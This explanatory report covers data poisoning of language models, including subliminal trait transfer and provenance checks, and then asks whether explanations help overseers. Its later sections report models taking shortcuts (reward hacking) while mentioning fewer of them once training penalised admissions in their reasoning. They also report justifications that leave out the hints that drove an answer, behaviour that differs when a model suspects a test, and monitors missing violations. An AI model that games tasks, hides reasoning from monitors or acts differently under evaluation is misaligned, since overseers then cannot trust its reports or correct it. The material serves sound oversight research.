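This works only if the student and teacher share a base model, that is, if both started from the same parameters. One possible explanation is that learning to imitate the teacher's numbers shifts the student's parameters a little towards the teacher's, and because both models started in the same place, the shift can bring other traits with it. A person reading the lists of numbers would not be able to see those traits in them.

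A fondness for cats is harmless, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have transmitted changed attitudes to politicians and misaligned behaviour in the same way. It counts the effect among the risks of data poisoning. The situation is plausible because developers often train models on text that other models have written.

People cannot catch this kind of poisoning by reading the data, because they recognise none of the poisoned examples. The formula for random samples still applies, but it gives a zero chance of detection however much they read. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that even tracing the behaviour back to the right data would leave it unclear how the two were connected. An investigator could point to the list of numbers but could not show a colleague what was wrong with it.

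Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by using a different fine-tuning method. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so those results cannot settle whether the effect depends on LoRA.

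Software has had some success in identifying traits that readers have been unable to detect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents a method that searches for a description of what a dataset would teach, and the method can identify the teacher's trait from the numbers. It still identified the trait when the researchers mixed the lists with unrelated data, as long as the mixture affected the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies such traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student, without using the data.

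These checks can also miss some traits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested an automatic auditor that could examine a finished student and some clean ones, but not the teacher. When the trait was a preference for a particular word, the auditor separated tainted students from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. When the trait was a broader behaviour, the auditor could neither detect nor identify it. A developer who relied on this auditor would catch a love of cats but might miss a more harmful trait.

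### What provenance records add

Provenance means where data came from and who has handled it since. It is useful because it does not depend on how convincing a document looks. A developer can decline to train on an unknown model's output, even a list of innocent-looking numbers, without understanding what effect the training would have.

Records also help readers find poisoned examples. If the 100 poisoned examples among the 5,140 all came from a group of new contributors who supplied 500 examples in total, a reader could sample at random from those 500 instead of the whole set. Someone who recognises three in ten poisoned examples would then need to read about 50 examples, rather than about 500, for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

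Gyevnár and colleagues measured how a provenance check affects AI agents. In a further 450 runs, some agents repeated the basic task, while others also had instructions to act as rigorous and sceptical scientists. A third group had those instructions and five checks: whether credible papers had used the dataset, whether it had downloads and other signs of use, whether its statistics looked odd, whether it agreed with related datasets, and whether somebody might have manipulated it.

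| Instructions to the agent | Runs in which it flagged the false dataset | Runs with false findings and no caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical scientist | 31% | 17% |
| Sceptical scientist with five checks | 77% | 0% |

Without either measure, the agents flagged the dataset in 8% of runs. Comparing the dataset with related ones best predicted whether an agent would rate the false data as high-risk, followed by spotting odd statistics such as impossible values. A human researcher could also do both, given the time.

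Even with all five checks, the agents used the false data somewhere in 40% of the runs. The most informative check needs honest data on the same question to compare against. If an attacker has published several false datasets that agree with each other, comparing them could make matters worse. Download counts and citations are even easier to fake, and Gyevnár and colleagues expect them to become less reliable as AI systems produce more of both.

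Different agents tended to catch different cases. Flagging a dataset whenever any one of the three agents told to be sceptical scientists objected would have raised detection by 41 percentage points. It would also have raised more false alarms, as adding any second checker does.

Knowing where a web page came from can be more useful for catching poisoned data than the page itself. Poison Fountain writes a new document for every request, so developers cannot block it with a list of known texts, but they can block its address. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching online communities for such addresses, because people announce their tools there. All three sources whose output they counted in Common Crawl were found this way.

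That would have missed most of the material, though. Common Crawl also held 4,353 documents that a trap tool had generated on two sites nobody had mentioned in the posts. These made up about 88% of all the tool output the researchers found. Ordinary filters would have removed nearly all of them because they contain little but titles and links. But filters let Poison Fountain's code through, and the address is the best clue for spotting it.

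Segre's *Envenenar la IA* points out that Article 10 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to have rigorous practices for checking where their data came from and how it was collected. The newspaper considers human supervision of billions of web documents unworkable, and the sampling arithmetic supports that view.

### Checking the output against what is known

Knowing where data came from does not help when a trusted source is the attacker, or when the developer has already trained the model. In those cases, a program can still check the model's answers. Alber and colleagues built one that compares a medical model's statements with a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in their tests, and roughly four in five of its flags were correct.

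This kind of check can catch a false statement whether it came from an attacker, a bad textbook or a hallucination. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that developers and health systems use it along with deliberate tests for planted misinformation. The check works best in fields with a large body of settled facts. It can't use a database to determine whether a summary of a patient's history left out the right details, or whether a hiring system ranked April fairly.

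A check inside the model can sometimes find faults that an outside reader could not. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained a version of the model from the Marks trial to produce a separate, candid review of its own answers. The reviews detected concealed exploitation of the invented quirks with 96% accuracy. Outside readers cannot tell that an answer panders to a preference they have never heard of. Without the extra training, the same model detected none of the exploitation when asked to review itself. The researchers already understood this fault, so the result does not show how well the method would find one they did not.

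### Which decisions remain for people

Even with good software, someone has to decide what counts as poison. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured Boeing over Airbus. A program can detect that hundreds of comments praise the same company, but they might come from a paid campaign or from people who like its aircraft. If developers removed every one-sided opinion, they would lose much of what people write. Deciding which comments to remove means judging what the model should learn, and the people who decide should be able to defend their choice.

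People also have to choose which sources to accept. Excluding anonymous contributors would make a fine-tuning set safer but probably less varied. Buying data from a contractor leaves the reading to the contractor, who may do it badly. These choices come early, with time to think, so it is fairer to hold a person responsible for them than for missing a trigger in a single answer. A manager who knew the risk and accepted a list of numbers from an unknown source can be blamed in a way that a reader who saw only numbers in it cannot.

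After a warning, the developer must decide how much to undo. If one contributor supplied a poisoned example, the developer can delete that example, everything from the same person, or everything from the same period. If the model has already learned from the data, the developer can retrain it, restrict what it may do, or accept the risk. Retraining a small fine-tuned model may take hours, but repeating the pretraining of a large one can take months, so a company will be tempted to treat an ambiguous warning as a false alarm.

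A hospital that buys a finished tool has fewer options, because it usually can't see the training data or the model's parameters. It can ask the vendor for records of where the data came from and who checked it, and refuse to buy without them. When another hospital reports a strange failure, staff can also search their own stored inputs and outputs for the same failure.

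## What an explanation must show to help an overseer

A hospital that cannot inspect a tool's training data or parameters may still get an explanation with each output. A radiologist uses the head-scan tool's coloured overlay to decide where to look and how far to trust the alert. The overlay can help with one of these decisions and still be a poor guide to the other.

### Four qualities of a useful explanation

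An explanation should be faithful, understandable, checkable and relevant to the decision. Lacking any one of these can make it useless.

An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what produced the output. In the earlier case, the tool reacts to a mark left by the emergency department's scanner. An overlay that colours a bright patch in the brain instead is unfaithful, even if the patch turns out to be blood.

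An explanation is *understandable* if the overseer can tell what it means. A list of every calculation inside the tool would be perfectly faithful, but no radiologist could understand it.

*Checkable* means the overseer can compare the explanation with something they know or can find out. Herbert, the human resources manager in Baum and colleagues' example, would understand an explanation that April was likely to resign within a year, but he could not test it. If the explanation was that she speaks no foreign language, he could see at once from her application that it was wrong.

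*Relevant* means that the explanation bears on the choice the overseer has to make. Blood and calcium both look bright on a CT scan, so the radiologist has to decide which one set off the alert. An overlay that correctly marks the bright spot helps only a little with that decision, because it just shows the spot's position.

The information an explanation should give depends on the person's role. A clinical safety officer may learn more from a list of the scans on which an AI tool often fails than from the reasons for any single alert. Someone buying the tool needs to know which patients its training data covered. A rejected job applicant needs reasons specific enough to dispute.

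### How an explanation can persuade without being faithful

Suppose the vendor adds a language model that writes a sentence for each alert, such as "bright area in the left temporal lobe, consistent with recent bleeding". The tool is still reacting to the scanner's mark, but the language model receives just the scan and the alert, with no information about how the tool produced the alert.

Most scans from the emergency department show bleeding, so the sentence is usually true of the patient. A radiologist who checks 50 of these sentences and finds blood nearly every time will come to trust them. None of the 50 correctly explained why the tool raised the alert, but the radiologist's checks could not reveal this because they tested only whether there was blood.

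When the hospital uses the same scanner for routine patients, the language model still has to justify every alert, so it describes an ambiguous area in a healthy brain as a possible bleed. The explanation is fluent and its source has an excellent record, which gives the radiologist a reason to accept a false alarm.

For a single decision, faithfulness can matter less than whether the overseer can check the claim. A radiologist who checks the location given in the sentence and sees a bleed can treat the patient, whatever set off the alert. Faithfulness is essential when the overseer uses explanations to predict how the tool will behave on the next case, or when the reason itself could be the fault, as it was when April's race and gender lowered her ranking.

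One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the supposed cause and run the system again. If the alert remains after someone erases the coloured patch from the scan, the patch probably did not cause it. If erasing the scanner's mark makes the alert disappear, the mark probably caused it, though someone has to suspect the mark before they can test it.

### Three methods for explaining an image classifier

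Engineers have several ways of explaining a model after training it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

*Feature attribution* highlights the parts of an input that most affect the output. For example, a network might estimate a patient's age group from an X-ray of the hand. For each pixel, the simplest method calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for the chosen age group would change as that pixel became brighter. It then draws a map in which pixels with large gradients stand out. These maps are often speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and averages the resulting maps.

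Suppose a simple network calculates its score as 3*a* + *b*, where *a* is the brightness of a corner of the image and *b* is the brightness of a wrist bone. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the map would correctly show that the corner matters more. In a real network, the gradients change from one image to the next, so a map of one X-ray may reveal little about how the network handles another.

*Concept activation* tests whether a concept a person has named affects a neural network's output. To test for stripes, a researcher runs pictures with and without stripes through the network and records its internal activity as a long list of numbers for each picture. The researcher then looks for the direction in which the numbers for striped pictures differ from the others. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with a three-neuron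 network. If the neurons' activity averages 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the input is about cats, the direction for "cat" runs from zero to the point with those coordinates.

Next, the researcher takes pictures from one class, such as a breed of dog, and calculates for each one whether moving the network's activity slightly in the stripe direction would raise the score for that breed. TCAV, the version that Adebayo and colleagues used, reports the share of pictures whose score would rise. A result of 0.9 means 90 pictures out of 100. The researcher compares this with the results for directions based on random pictures, since even a meaningless direction will raise some scores.

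*Training point ranking* lists the training examples that most influenced a particular output. The direct approach would be to remove one example, train the model again and see what changed, but a set of 10,000 examples would then need 10,000 rounds of training. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence of *z* on *x* ≈ −∇L(*x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *x* is the case to explain. The terms ∇L(*x*) and ∇L(*z*) describe how the model's error on *x* and *z* would change if its parameters shifted. H describes how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the parameters shift. A large negative result means that giving *z* more weight in training would reduce the error on *x*.

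Ranking examples one at a time can understate the effect of poisoning. In the earlier spam filter, removing one of the rival's 160 planted emails lowers the bakery's spam estimate only from 80% to 79.9%, because the other 159 have the same effect. In the case of the invented word, removing one of the 20 planted emails changes nothing. The effects are less clear-cut in larger models, but an investigator should still look for groups of similar examples near the top of the list rather than a single example.

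### The planted-signal experiment

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether these methods would help someone who does not know what is wrong with a model. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the X-rays. They also cite a real case, a hip fracture model whose decisions depended on the type of scanner.

They built flawed models by adding a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, they put the tag "MGH" on every image of a patient who had not reached puberty. The other images were X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs.

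To confirm that a model relied on its signal, the researchers took images the model had placed in other classes, added the signal, and counted how many the model then placed in the planted class. They called a model flawed if more than 85% of the images switched to that class, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every signal tested.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the highlighting methods picked it out. But the methods also tended to highlight the tag for sound models that ignored it. The researchers compared the maps from sound models with the map that a model relying entirely on the tag should produce. Visual similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high.

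Concept testing raised fewer false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them by name. It detected the blurred background poorly even when someone tested for it by name. Training point ranking returned more images containing the signal when the model was flawed, but the researchers had to start from an image that contained it.

They then tested the methods on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible false signals. They also compared the explanations with a control that showed only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

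| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted regions (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who were not warned did not reject the flawed model, whichever explanation method they saw. The explanations lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that is neutral about a model may well release it. Among the warned participants, only those who saw the concept test rejected the flawed model.

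Comparing the two models' ratings gives more mixed results. Participants shown highlighted regions or concept tests gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, so these explanations gave them some useful information. With influential training images, the two medians were the same. When participants had the concept test, the warning also lowered their median rating of the sound model by a point, so it may have made them more suspicious of models in general without making them better at telling the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle whether it did.

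The experiment covered only image classifiers, and judging a dog-breed model is very different from reading hospital scans. A radiologist would have a better idea of which parts of an image should matter.

### What this means for data poisoning

A backdoor's trigger is the kind of signal that Adebayo and colleagues studied, except that an attacker has chosen it so that nobody will think of it. An explanation of an ordinary scan is unlikely to reveal the trigger, because the scan does not contain it. If a scan does contain a visible trigger, such as a small tag, the overlay may colour the tag and leave the brain blank, which would alert an attentive radiologist. The results for the blurred background suggest that explanations would help least against triggers that people cannot see.

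These methods are more useful for confirming a suspicion. Suppose another hospital reports that its tool misses bleeds on scans carrying a certain label. The vendor could test that label as a concept, or add it to old scans and see whether the tool's answers change. The researchers used the second test to check their own models, and it needs no explanation method.

### Whether explanations help overseers reject wrong advice

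An explanation improves oversight if it leads people to reject more of the faulty outputs without rejecting many more of the sound ones. But it can easily make every output look more convincing instead.

In the earlier signal detection example, an explanation that only made the overseer more trusting might reduce false alarms from 495 to 99. Staff would have fewer alerts to handle and might well be pleased, but 26 more faults would get through.

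A 2026 experiment by the UK AI Security Institute showed a similar danger when the overseer was software. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated security exercise. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51% when it also saw the agent's full written reasoning.

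OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained why the monitor did worse. Without a false alarm rate, we also can't tell whether the monitor became less able to recognise violations or just less likely to report the ones it recognised. The two models belong to the same family and may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, so the institute could not try a monitor from another company.

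However, Exame mentions tests presented at the machine learning conference ICML in which written reasoning helped a monitor notice problems that it had missed when it saw only the actions.

The evidence that explanations help people is fairly weak. The trial in which faulty ChatGPT advice lowered Pakistani physicians' scores did not compare advice with and without reasons, so we can't tell whether the written arguments made things worse. Adebayo and colleagues cite several older studies in which practitioners and researchers struggled to find false signals even with explanations. They also cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which highlighting regions of an image helped people no more than showing them similar pictures from the training data.

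Explanations probably help most when checking them takes much less effort than redoing the task. If a medical chatbot quotes the relevant sentence of a guideline, a doctor can check the quote against the guideline. If it writes three paragraphs of argument instead, the doctor has to work through the whole diagnosis to find any flaw, and a busy doctor may judge the argument by how well it reads.

### How faithful written reasoning is

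Many language models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easy to understand because it is in ordinary language, but its faithfulness is much less certain, since the model's parameters can affect the answer in ways that never appear in the text.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in April 2025 by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hint.

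An overseer who read one of those justifications would have seen an argument for the wrong answer but nothing about what caused the system to give it. The invented sentence about the temporal lobe had the same flaw, but these justifications came from the system itself.

An explanation that leaves out a hint is not always unfaithful, though. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps even when the text never names it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The 25% and 39% are therefore better read as how often the text disclosed the hint than as how often the reasoning was faithful. Disclosure still matters most to an overseer, because a reader cannot react to an influence that the text does not mention.

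### When training penalises admissions

A company can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google inadvertently applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, also called reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

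If training penalizes a model for shortcuts that appear in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. Both raise its score, so training can reinforce either one.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

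If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, say from 1,000 to 1,260, the model would have mentioned 888 of them at the start and about 801 at the end. An overseer who counted the admissions would see a drop of about 10% and report an improvement, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had grown from 112 to about 459.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

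Google monitors written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and considers this one of its most effective techniques. According to the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids using the monitors' findings as a training signal in order to protect the technique. Such a policy is hard to keep. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward system during training of Anthropic's Mythos model. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

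Even perfectly disciplined training would not guarantee that a model's written reasoning stays informative. Thezvi reads Google's report as showing that Gemini 4 Argon can often get past monitors of its reasoning, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. This suggests that written reasoning is a better guide on hard problems, which a model has to work out in writing, than on easy ones. Models can also solve a growing range of problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

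### Translating internal activity into text

Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models. The team used to aim mainly at a full account of a model's mechanisms. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly out of concern that models' written reasoning will become less informative.

One promising approach is to translate a model's internal activity directly into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model under study:

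1. The researchers record the model's activity at one point as a list of numbers.
2. The first copy turns the numbers into a written description.
3. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
4. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

If the description omits something important, the second copy should have more trouble reconstructing the numbers, so training favours informative descriptions. The researchers found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to interpret, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that lets the second copy reconstruct the numbers but misleads a human reader.

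Anthropic has used the method to investigate its own models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, researchers found descriptions indicating that the model was treating some situations as tests, although it had not said so in its output. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes an early version of the same model that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. Investigating data poisoning requires a similar search, although in this case nobody had planted the data on purpose.

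The method also avoids the main limitation of concept testing, because nobody has to name the suspected signal in advance. In an automated exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents given the descriptions outperformed agents using other tools. They could succeed without access to the model's training data, which three of the four human teams in the earlier auditing exercise had. The exercise does not show that the method would reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears during the investigation.

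The descriptions can contain false claims, and they vary with the part of the network that researchers examine. Dubach therefore argues in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that auditors should confirm recurring themes independently before treating them as findings. There is some evidence that the descriptions are faithful in particular cases, since researchers changed the model's output by editing a description and feeding the result back into the model.

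Lindsey takes a similar view. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for monitoring deployed models, but his team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Training could also make the tools less reliable. A company that rewarded models for innocent descriptions would repeat Google's mistake at a deeper level. A hospital that uses a model over the internet cannot see the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the vendor to run the tool and report the results honestly.

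### Whether tested reliability matters more

Some people would rather have a well-tested system than a well-explained one. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they help. The Swedish breast-screening trial showed a benefit without testing whether the AI's marks on the images accurately reflected the basis for its assessments.

Information about reliability can also help an overseer directly. In the trial of behavioural nudges, accuracy figures and traffic lights helped physicians without giving medical reasons. Some software provides similar warnings. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies shortcuts, and a small detector that picks it up while the model runs. Such a detector can be valuable if it is usually right, even if it doesn't explain what went wrong.

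This argument is strong for tasks where hospitals or companies soon learn the right answer and the cases stay much the same, but weaker for unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. A backdoor can therefore go unnoticed, because the tests may never include the input that triggers it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a November 2026 study that Exame describes, six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real coding sessions, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still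 useful for comparing models, though they did not give the exact rate of misbehaviour.

The overseer also has to decide which outputs to doubt, even when a tool has a good record. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the radiologist still has to find the 5% of outputs that are wrong. A confidence score could help with this as much as an explanation could, provided the score is low when the tool is wrong. In hiring, neither a good record nor a confidence score is enough, because Herbert has to answer for the reasons as well as the result.

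Organisations can test the value of an explanation as they would test the system. A hospital could plant faults in the tool's output, show radiologists the overlay for a random half of the cases, and compare their hit and false alarm rates with and without it. Some of the faults should be of a kind the radiologists have not been warned about, since Adebayo and colleagues' participants did worst without a warning.

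The test would need to be fairly large. If the overlay raised the hit rate from 70% to 80%, the hospital would need about 290 planted faults in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A vendor that sells to many hospitals could run the test once and publish the result, including the false alarm rate.
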